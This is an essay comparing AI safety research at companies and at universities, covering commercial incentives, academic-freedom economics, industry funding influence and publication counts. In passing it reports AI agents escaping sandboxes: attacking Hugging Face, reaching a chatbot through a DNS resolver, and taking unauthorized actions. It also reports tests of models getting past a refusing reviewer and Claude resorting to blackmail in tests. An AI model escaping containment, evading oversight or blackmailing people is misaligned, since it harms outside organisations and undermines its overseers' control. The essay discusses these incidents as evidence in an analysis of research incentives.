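OpenAI's response to the attack is some of the best evidence that a company will accept commercial costs for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two separate delays to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned run for longer, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.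 Accounts of a paused training run in August combine the two delays.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the two-week pause began in late July. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, when the largest run was still on hold, and restarted that run on 28 August. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It did say that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment experiments to its more secure systems first, so other research had to wait.

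Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. The delay was short, however, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It is also unclear how much choice the company had, since safety experts quoted in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought that OpenAI's own policy might already have required a pause.

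A second pause is harder to dismiss. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was not supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. This looks far less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI again stopped running its most capable models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced it had resumed frontier training on 23 October, four weeks after disclosing the escape, with internet access barred. Astra was already on sale by then, so the pause mainly delayed future models.

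The second escape also showed that the August improvements had not been enough. OpenAI had access and a strong motive to prevent another embarrassing incident, and had spent heavily on doing so, but it still overlooked a route out of the sandbox, as any other organization could have.

### Who pays for the harm?

Both pauses followed an incident that OpenAI could not ignore. Many harms are easier to ignore, and a company's commercial motive to study a harm depends on how much that harm costs it. In 2021 AI100's *SQ8. What should the roles of academia and industry be*, part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, noted that companies have strong incentives to act on privacy and fairness if they want to keep their customers satisfied. It added that a company may want to be seen to act without wanting to get the answer right.

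Suppose, for example, that a flaw in an AI product will do $1 million of damage, and that finding and fixing it would cost $200,000. The fix is worth the money for society as a whole. But a company that cares only about profit will pay for it only if it expects to bear more than a fifth of the damage, through refunds, lost sales, legal claims or new regulation.

Companies have the strongest motive to study safety when customers notice the harm. For example, a business might let an AI agent manage its files but have an automatic reviewer that can refuse risky actions. If the agent gets round the reviewer and deletes a database, the business will soon find out, ask for compensation and perhaps switch to a rival's agent. If the AI company had to bear $400,000 of $1 million in damage, a $200,000 fix that prevented the deletion would save it twice what it cost.

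OpenAI tests for this kind of failure by giving a model an office task, having the reviewer refuse an action, and watching whether the model stops, looks for a safer way, tries again or exploits a weakness to get past the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get round the reviewer in these tests. The company also treats good behaviour as a selling point. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." Buyers can't easily check this claim, but they will notice if their own agent deletes things.

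Customers notice safeguards too, and they don't always like them. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and said it would adjust them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Customers may put up with some delay when a safeguard protects them, but when it protects someone else from being hacked, they get the delay without the benefit.

Companies have much less motive to fix a harm that customers do not notice. Suppose a chatbot agrees with people's mistaken beliefs about saving for retirement. They enjoy the conversation, save too little and find out 20 years later, when few of them remember the chatbot. If the company pays for one-twentieth of the damage, it bears $50,000, a quarter of the cost of the fix. It may even lose money by fixing the problem if users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. The fix may also be expensive, since the agents in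 Chen and colleagues' study made the least progress on sycophancy.

A company might still work on such a problem because its staff think it important, or because it expects the harm to come to light eventually. Outsiders can expose the harm sooner. If a university study measured the losses and newspapers reported the findings, customers would have a reason to complain and the company would have a commercial reason to act, but only because someone else had asked the question first.

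People who aren't customers may notice at once when they are harmed, but they have no business to take elsewhere, so they have to rely on the law, regulators or bad publicity. If the AI company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage in the example, spending $200,000 saves it only $100,000.

The Hugging Face attack was a harm of this kind. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure its models' hacking ability. That is a sensible way to test a model, but it leaves other organisations dependent on the sandbox for protection. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal runs with software tools that it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every such run. Wider monitoring would have used computing power that OpenAI could spend on research, while much of the benefit would have gone to organisations that its agents might otherwise attack. OpenAI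 has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia, according to Kahn.

OpenAI was not alone in leaving safeguards off. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the leading companies often have not been through much safety testing and run without internal safeguards. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan said, as quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Chan had recent contact with the industry, having just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.

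OpenAI extended its monitoring and delayed its research after the attack, and Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents, which suggests that companies have some concern for outsiders. But publicity and the threat of regulation can give a company a commercial reason to act only once somebody discovers the harm. Anthropic faced no commercial consequences from Claude's break-in in January for about seven months, because nobody at the company knew about it.

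### What staff want and what managers decide

Defenders of company research can reply that profit is not the only motive. Many people join AI companies because they care about safety, and they may work on harms that cost their employer nothing. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter about slowing frontier development, even though what they were asking for could delay their own companies' products. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

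Critics answer that staff can care about a question without being able to work on it. A university researcher with an unfashionable idea can usually pursue it on a small scale, but someone at a company may need approval even to use its model. Managers decide how many people and how much computing power a project gets, and they can end it. After Google's dispute with its AI ethics researchers, AI100 observed that a company can easily withdraw support from an ethics group whose findings conflict with its near-term business interests.

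Managers' authority can also help safety work. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and assigned researchers from the first stage of model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features. Concerned researchers could not have arranged this on their own, and few university departments could move 150 people to a new problem.

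The transfers were temporary, however. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team could return to its old job once it had met certain security standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the two companies' pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down." The same concern applies to research, because a question that takes five years to answer needs managers who will keep funding it after the incident that prompted it has left the news.

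## The case for university research, and the limits on its freedom

A tenured professor can spend five years on one question without a manager's approval, even if no company would pay for the research or a company would prefer that nobody asked the question. Economists describe this freedom as a *control right*, the right to make decisions that no contract settles in advance. A company's managers hold this right over its research and can redirect a scientist at any time, whereas university scientists hold it themselves.

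Freedom also helps universities hire people for less than a company would have to pay them. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) modeled this trade-off between freedom and pay in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*. In their model, letting scientists choose their own work can make sense even if the only goal is a product to sell.

### Freedom in place of pay

In the model, an idea must pass through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage, a scientist can follow the practical line of work, which succeeds with probability p, or do other work that does not advance the product. Scientists learn which they prefer only after studying the idea, and they prefer the practical line with probability α.

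A university pays scientists a wage w and lets them choose what to work on. A company makes them follow the practical line of research. There is a 1 − α chance that a scientist would rather do something else, in which case following the practical line is as bad as losing an amount of money z. The company must therefore pay w + (1 − α)z to hire anyone.

If success at this stage is worth Π, the expected gain from employing one scientist is

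Company: pΠ − w − (1 − α)z  
University: αpΠ − w

The company's control makes a difference only when the scientist would have chosen something else. In that case, control is worth pΠ to the company on average and costs the scientist z, so the university does better when pΠ is less than z. The probability α drops out because it affects only how often that case arises.

Aghion and colleagues illustrate the argument with salaries of $100,000 in a university and $200,000 in a company. If scientists prefer the practical line 60% of the time, the $100,000 pay gap equals 0.4 × z, so z is $250,000. If each stage also has a 50% chance of success, the university is the better place for any stage whose success is worth less than $500,000.

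The table applies these numbers to a three-stage project that would end in a product worth $2.7 million. It starts with the last stage, because the value of success at one stage is the expected gain from the next.

| Stage | Value of success (Π) | Expected gain in a company | Expected gain in a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | $2,700,000 | $1,150,000 | $710,000 |
| Second | $1,150,000 | $375,000 | $245,000 |
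| First | $375,000 | −$12,500 | $12,500 |

The best plan is to do the first stage in a university and the other two in a company. A company that owned the idea from the beginning would drop it, because it could expect to lose $12,500. Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never best to start in a company and finish in a university, no matter how the chances of success vary between stages.

Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, which estimated that scientists will give up roughly 20–30% of their salary for more freedom. This figure may understate the value of freedom, because scientists who would refuse a company job at any salary tend not to apply for one.

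The model is harder to apply to AI because it assumes an endless supply of scientists. Under that assumption, company hiring never leaves a university short of them, but in AI it can. Much of the pay gap that Akcigit and colleagues found among top earners probably reflects competition for scarce people rather than compensation for lost freedom.

A company could try to offer freedom too. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google let some employees spend a day a week on their own research interests. But a manager who redirects a scientist to the practical line gains (1 − α)pΠ on average, and this gain rises as a project approaches the market, from $75,000 at the first stage in the example to $540,000 at the third. A scientist who joins a company on the promise of freedom therefore has reason to doubt that it will last. University administrators don't share in the profits, so they have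 little reason to interfere at any stage.

### New lines of research

In a second version of the model, a scientist who strays from the practical line of research sometimes opens up a new field instead of achieving nothing. Suppose straying has a 10% chance of starting a line of research worth $1 million. That adds $100,000 to the value of leaving the scientist alone, and the point at which a company should take over rises from $500,000 to $700,000. The company ignores this benefit because the new line is so far from a product that it would lose money at company salaries.

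*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010) looked for this pattern in research on genetically engineered mice. DuPont held a patent on Cre-lox, a method for switching genes on in particular types of cell, and at first restricted how academics could use it. In the late 1990s it relaxed the restrictions under an agreement with the US National Institutes of Health. Academics had always been able to work freely with another type of engineered mouse, the knock-out mouse, so research on those mice served as the comparison.

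After the agreement, annual public-sector research building on Cre-lox mice rose by 47%. The increase came from papers with keywords not previously used for work on the same mouse, a rough sign that researchers were exploring new topics. This shows how academics responded to better access to a tool, but not what they would have done in a company. For AI, it suggests that the freedom to choose a question is more useful to researchers who also have access to the models.

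### Questions with no market

In the model, research has value only if it eventually leads to something a company can sell. A study of whether chatbots make people lonelier may never do that. A funder who cared only about sales would not pay a company or a university to do it, so such work needs another justification.

The traditional argument for subsidising research, which Aghion and colleagues trace to the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, is that knowledge benefits many people who don't pay for it, so companies do too little research. As Aghion and colleagues point out, this doesn't explain why the subsidy should go to universities, since a government could pay a company to do the research.

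Control rights help explain why a government shouldn't pay a company to research the harms of its own product. If a government paid an AI company to find out whether the company's chatbot made people lonelier, the study's manager would work for the organisation that stood to lose from the answer. Even an honest manager would have many chances to choose a shorter study or a less sensitive measure. A professor who takes no money from the company doesn't have that conflict of interest.

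But a professor is also free to ignore the question. If few researchers find it interesting, α is low, and a subsidy without conditions may produce very little work on it. In the model, an employer who can tell people to look for an answer is better when that answer would be very valuable to the public. The employer could be a government institute rather than a company. An institute has no product to protect, although ministers may have their own reasons to avoid some subjects.

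Private donors face the same difficulty. In a discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), one commenter warned against endowing a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commenter suspected that the university would take the money, let its professors carry on as before and add "AGI safety" to its press releases. The commenter preferred to fund a specific project led by a specific professor, which gives the donor more say but leaves the professor with less freedom.

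### Rewards for free researchers

Professors are free to ignore fashionable topics, but universities reward some choices more than others. Aghion and colleagues think weak incentives can be useful. A prize or the prospect of citations may persuade scientists with only a mild preference for another topic to do more practical work, while those with strong preferences carry on as before. Aghion and colleagues end their paper by asking whether rewards for citations guide scientists towards useful projects or just create fads.

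Some people in the AI safety community think the rewards do a lot of damage. In the same forum discussion, a critic argued that the need to publish makes academics concentrate on work they can do with current systems and on small problems they can solve quickly. The critic wanted researchers to spend longer trying to understand the central difficulties, even if they published nothing for some time. Others thought graduate students would get better supervision in a university but would mostly work on irrelevant problems.

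The post defends academic publishing while conceding that universities are bureaucratic and slow. It argues that writing a paper forces people to turn a vague worry into a definite problem, and that reviewers then test the solution.

Both sides cited interpretability research. A sceptic of universities noted that much of the progress in working out what the parts of a neural network do had come from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The other side replied that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. These methods explain individual predictions, while Olah's work examines a network's internal mechanisms, so the examples don't show which kind of institution is better at interpretability.

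The complaint about current systems has become much less convincing. The critic expected AGI to be quite different from them, but today's most capable models are still neural networks, and methods developed on earlier ones have proved useful. The complaint about quick problems still applies, because researchers face the same pressure to publish whatever kind of system they study.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post by a PhD student, tried to estimate how much useful work academics produce despite these incentives. It estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, and assumed that their work was 80% less useful for the safety of very advanced AI than work aimed directly at it. If 1% of the work of 90,000 academics were relevant, that would equal the work of 900 full-time researchers, or 180 after the 80% discount.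 At the time, people often estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe.

The answer depends almost entirely on what share of academic work is relevant, which nobody had measured. One commenter thought researchers connected with effective altruism were doing about 70% of the work by value, which would require a much larger discount. The post lists nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, but rates two from the effective altruism community in 2019 alone as more significant. However, perhaps a third of that community's safety research took place at universities, so the two groups overlapped.

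Reviewers can also push researchers away from some useful work. An audit of a chatbot goes out of date when the company releases a new version, so repeating it every few months would benefit users. But the third repetition would be hard to publish in a venue that requires new ideas. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes another bias, which is that leading journals favor large data sets and experiments run on the platform itself. Usually the company has both. An independent researcher may have to pay every participant, while a social media company can run an experiment on millions of users.

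The small open-weight models that university groups can afford to run also limit which questions they can answer. A researcher may be free to ask about failures that appear only in the most capable models, such as those in OpenAI's internal trial, but have no way to study them.

A researcher on a three-year grant usually needs results before applying for the next one, so a five-year study of chatbot users is risky. Governments can also stop funding a subject. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the US government spent $267 million on grants for research on misinformation and disinformation during the Biden administration, and has since cut back or ended some of this funding. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024 alone. Most of that presumably went on products, but even 1% of it would exceed the government's four-year total.

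### Company money in universities

When public money is scarce, researchers may turn to companies. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to cooperate with people who protect public health, and they set up a research fund. By 1986 the fund had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The people in charge rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive.

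Abdalla and Abdalla argued that technology companies were in a similar position after their public image worsened in the late 2010s. They found that all but one of the ethics workshops held from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. New Statesman (2021) reported that, according to the final version of their paper, 58% of the AI ethics faculty surveyed in North America were "looking to Big Tech for money".

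The comparison with tobacco has limits. Lawsuits exposed internal documents showing what tobacco companies hoped to gain from their grants. Abdalla and Abdalla had no similar evidence about technology companies and did not claim that these companies were trying to influence universities. They also admitted choosing the comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes. The comparison may help start a discussion, but it doesn't measure how much influence companies have.

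*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

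Company-funded papers had almost twice the median citations of publicly funded ones. The money may have paid for better experiments, or companies may have picked researchers who were already successful. Either way, funding type explains only about 2% of the variation in citations between individual papers. The paper gives 13.3%, but the reported correlation of 0.133 has to be squared to get the share of variation explained.

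Another of its headline numbers is misleading. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages are based on each group's h5-index, the largest number h such that h of its papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. Larger groups tend to have a higher threshold and a smaller percentage of papers that reach it, even if their papers are just as good.

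The evidence that company-funded research is insular is also weak. Company-funded papers cited each other about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but the equivalent gap was even larger for publicly funded and unfunded papers. The work that company-funded papers cited was only about three months newer on average, at 4.79 years old compared with 5.03 for unfunded papers.

If about a tenth of these papers had company funding, most university AI research does not depend on it directly. The true share is probably higher, since authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder, and a company may provide free computing or access to a model instead of money. But neither the amount of funding nor citation counts show whether companies change what researchers study.

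### Influence without false results

A company can affect a field's conclusions without asking anyone to change a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how it can do this by funding researchers whose honest work already suits its interests. Suppose that 100 researchers study whether a product is harmful. Half use methods that usually detect harm, half use methods that usually miss it, and each publishes one paper a year. The company then gives grants to 20 people in the second group, which lets them each publish three papers a year. The share of papers using methods that usually miss harm rises from 50% to 64%, even though no researcher has changed their methods.

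Something like this happened in medicine, where drug companies supported heart researchers whose methods tended to produce findings that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Many of those researchers became prominent in their field and could then affect the careers of people who had never taken the companies' money.

A company can also pay for good research on causes of a problem other than its own product. Coca-Cola funded studies of the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a parallel in social media research, where companies have funded or assisted studies of how to discourage users from sharing false stories. Such studies may help, but they treat users' behaviour as the problem, and researchers who work on them have less time to study how the platform chooses what people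 see.

Statistical choices can also matter. One Meta study of Facebook's benefits for well-being used a lenient threshold, accepting p-values below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as large if there were no real effect.) Meta and outside academics later studied what happened when people stopped using its platform before the 2020 US election. They found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for having tested many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant. The correction was good practice, but the same result would have counted as an effect under the lenient standard Meta used for benefits.

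A later study by some of the same researchers, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of influence across a whole field. It checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for any author who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period for which the journal requires authors to declare competing interests. Of these papers, 49% had such a tie, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere.

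Company support went mostly to a few people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie to a company, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Ties were more common among the academics who edited the papers, 34% of whom had one. The study also seems to have missed a great deal of funding, since only 14% of the years of company funding listed on the editors' CVs could be found in public records.

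The researchers sorted the papers into five topics. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. One would expect this pattern if company support drew attention towards users and away from products. For mental health, political behaviour and social networks, however, the share of papers with ties was about average. If companies were steering academics away from every awkward subject, ties would probably be rarer in research on mental health.

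The study defines a tie broadly, so a psychologist who wrote one paper with a Microsoft researcher three years earlier could count, even if the two had never discussed social media. The study also can't show whether companies changed anyone's choice of topic or supported people who had already chosen. It covers social media rather than AI, though some of the companies are the same.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues want universities to keep working with companies, because collaboration gives academics data that they couldn't otherwise get. They want journals to check authors' declarations and governments to pay for more independent research. They also advise academics to find out whether a company will see the results before it decides whether to continue a project. If it will, the company might end the project before the academic has finished answering the question, even if the academic was free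 to choose it.

### Professors who join AI companies

AI companies have hired some of the professors best known for studying AI's effects. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that between May and July, Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. All three had published research on the potential economic benefits of very advanced AI. In July, the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, minutes after receiving the most prestigious award in mathematics. All four are on leave from their universities.

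Researchers have good reasons to move to AI companies, which offer data and computing power that universities lack, as well as higher pay. Tsimerman's move adds an exceptional mathematician to safety research, and no university could have ordered him to take up the subject. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's impact on workers, expects the economists to press their new employers to release more data. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, says that the company publishes its research even when the findings reflect badly on AI.

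Kinder also worries about losing independent experts. Few people understand both the technology and its economic effects, and fewer still have the public's trust, so it matters if several of them can no longer speak freely. Politicians and journalists need someone to assess what the companies publish. In July, for example, Google released a report that found AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated this in their headlines.

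Professors on leave at a company can return to their universities and choose their own questions again, but until then the company decides what they may publish. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. Carson did not name the companies, so nobody can check what the papers said or why the companies objected. But he chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of several leading AI firms, so he isn't an obvious enemy of the industry.

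The prospect of a company job may affect people who never take one. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said in an interview from a former office at MIT that most people on that floor had some idea of a future in which they worked for Anthropic. Casper thinks this can narrow the questions that researchers ask and the policies they recommend. Even without hearing from Anthropic, a young researcher can see that some papers would make a job there less likely.

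In May, Casper publicly promised never to work for a big technology company, but would still accept an AI company's money through a third party, partly because federal funding for science has become uncertain. This is a reasonable compromise for one person, but it shows how hard it would be for a whole department to avoid the industry's money.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier explain why they chose to stay at Stanford and the University of Texas. They fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as professors and students leave for the companies that build it. They acknowledge that they are giving up the access company researchers have to models months ahead of anything the public can try. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. If the companies'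 advantage grows, academics will find it harder to keep up with the systems they are supposed to assess.

For some questions, however, the companies' data is less useful than it looks. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time before leaving in May, had pushed the company to share information about how people use ChatGPT. When officials at a summit in India asked in February about its effects on jobs, Mishkin explained that a worker's conversations with a chatbot give only part of the answer. Researchers can't learn from them that the worker's employer is about to give the job to an AI agent, but they can learn it by watching the employer reorganise its work. A university economist can do that research with the employer's permission, without working at an AI company.

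## What companies and universities publish about safety

If company incentives discourage research on some questions, company researchers should publish less about them than university researchers do. In the most direct comparison, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research.

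Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, but published much less about bias, misinformation and medicine. Both devoted about the same share to persuasion and flattery.

### How the count worked

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a public database of research. Strauss and colleagues searched it for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model" or "GPT". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They included research blog posts but left out product promotions and system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models.

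Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for papers written by people from several institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

Strauss and colleagues searched for safety papers using words such as "bias", "alignment" and "testing". They then had an OpenAI language model read each title and abstract, decide whether the paper was about safety or reliability, and put it in one of eight categories. Their definition was broad enough to include privacy, performance benchmarks and work on making chatbots more helpful, so some of the papers they counted as safety research could equally be called product development.

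The researchers searched all the papers, not only the safety ones, for keywords related to high-risk uses and behaviours. The medical keywords included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses.

Google wrote 63% of the company papers in this study, Microsoft wrote 24%, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta wrote about 4% each. The count probably misses some of Meta's work, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website.

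### More safety papers, but on different topics

Safety made up 16.7% of the companies' papers (255 of 1,527) and 12.2% of the universities' (438 of 3,578). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received many more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22.

Topic explains only part of that difference. After Strauss and colleagues accounted for topic, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%. This shows that other researchers notice companies' safety research, but not that the research is better, because citations partly reflect how many people use a company's models and methods.

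These figures suggest that companies do not neglect safety research altogether. Critics have a stronger case about which topics companies choose. Strauss and colleagues write that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias in generative AI. That may be an overstatement, since their charts give no number where an institution had fewer than ten papers in a category. They also put each paper in just one category, so a company's test for racial bias might be counted under testing. Even so, universities clearly do most of the work on ethics and bias.

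The keyword search found that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses or behaviours. The table breaks this down by topic. Its last column shows how many papers the companies would have published if they had covered each topic at the universities' rate.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the university rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 23 |
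| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 23 |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 15 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 12 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 1 |

Medicine and misinformation account for all of the overall gap. The remaining topics add up to 3.5% of company papers and 3.2% of university papers. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate.

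The counts of papers on behaviour are too small to rule out a modest difference, but they don't show that companies avoid the subject more than universities do. Both groups neglected it, and Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them. The count ends before OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, so it misses any research that episode prompted. The peer-reviewed version of the study, published in 2026, uses the same sample.

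Many of the papers in the table are not about risk. The language model classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research. The others could include a demonstration that a model can summarise a hospital's records.

On the other hand, the keywords miss a lot of research on how people use AI. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), the researchers' own summary of the study, puts the share of generative AI papers on "real-world deployment impacts" at only 4%. That is misleading, because 4% is the share of company papers that matched the keywords. A study of how chatbots change how children do homework would count only if its abstract contained one of the listed words.

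### Safety topics that pay

An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorts 80 safety papers by topic. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. The study covers only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, so it can't show whether these companies neglect bias.

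The largest group, 31 papers, was about training models with human feedback. Researchers first developed this technique for safety, but it also made chatbots much more useful, so in the two-task model, safety and product work were complements here. Another 19 papers were about interpretability, ten about making models reliable in unfamiliar situations or under attack, and nine about testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies. The other categories had three papers or fewer.

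Delaney and colleagues knew that companies don't publish everything, so they also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. They considered its reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. They identified three kinds of work that companies had little reason to take up, and which might progress slowly unless governments, donors or universities supported them:

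- *Model organisms* are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving people, so that they can study it. A convincing demonstration might encourage regulation or help someone sue the company.
- *Multi-agent safety* concerns what happens when AI systems interact. If the harm comes from several companies' systems together, it may be unclear which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it.
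- *Safety by design* means looking for new ways to build AI that would be safer from the start, for example by proving mathematically that a system stays within certain limits. It is speculative and unlikely to improve the products a company sells now.

The search found three company papers on these subjects in total. That count was too low for multi-agent safety, because the search missed relevant DeepMind work such as *Melting Pot 2.0*, whose title contains none of the search terms.

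The legal deterrent has also been weaker than this analysis might suggest. Anthropic published Kutasov and colleagues' study of why Claude resorted to blackmail in tests, even though it could be at least as awkward in court as a study of a deliberately flawed model.

Commercial incentives don't easily explain companies' interpretability research either. It was the second-largest category of papers, although Delaney and colleagues thought it would do little for a company's reputation with most customers. They thought it might attract technical staff and eventually lead to better models. Anthropic alone wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, which may reflect the interests of its founders and staff more than those of companies in general.

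### Counts that reach the end of 2025

Safety research has grown since the period Delaney and colleagues studied. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, an increase from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Most of the growth came after 2023.

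Silva and Oduro defined safety much more narrowly than Strauss and colleagues, limiting it to risks from highly capable systems, such as misuse and loss of control. They classified most work on social bias, privacy and discrimination as ethics. Ethics papers made up 6.0% of the total in 2025.

Sorting papers by machine is unreliable for borderline cases. When Silva and Oduro had a second language model relabel samples of the papers, a human reader who settled the disagreements agreed with the original label 73% of the time. The same problem presumably affects the categories in the Strauss study.

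Silva and Oduro did not separate companies from universities, so their figures don't show how the two differ. But they make it harder to blame companies alone for the lack of research on AI in use. Only 0.8% of safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, and only 1.1% on data from human participants. Even if companies wrote half of the safety papers and never studied a deployed system, only 1.6% of the rest would have used such evidence. Ethics researchers used it more often, but still in only 4.8% of papers.

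The study also shows that ethics kept a fairly steady share of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and that fairness and discrimination were the largest topic within ethics. Since the field as a whole had not lost interest in bias, the companies' retreat from bias research that Strauss and colleagues describe probably has something to do with companies in particular.

Some of it may be a change of vocabulary. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public writing, found the language of ethics in 31 of 180 research texts. Two of the three texts that used it most were collaborations with outsiders. In material for wider audiences, OpenAI mostly wrote about "safety" instead. A company could study unfair treatment of users as a fault in its model's behaviour, and a language model given the abstract might then classify the paper as alignment research.

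### Why the topics differ

Companies' share of papers on accuracy was twice that of universities, but their share of papers on misinformation was about a third that of universities. This is what one would expect if companies mainly study harms that affect their own business. A company can lose customers when its chatbot invents facts, but the people misled by false news stories written with a chatbot are often not its customers.

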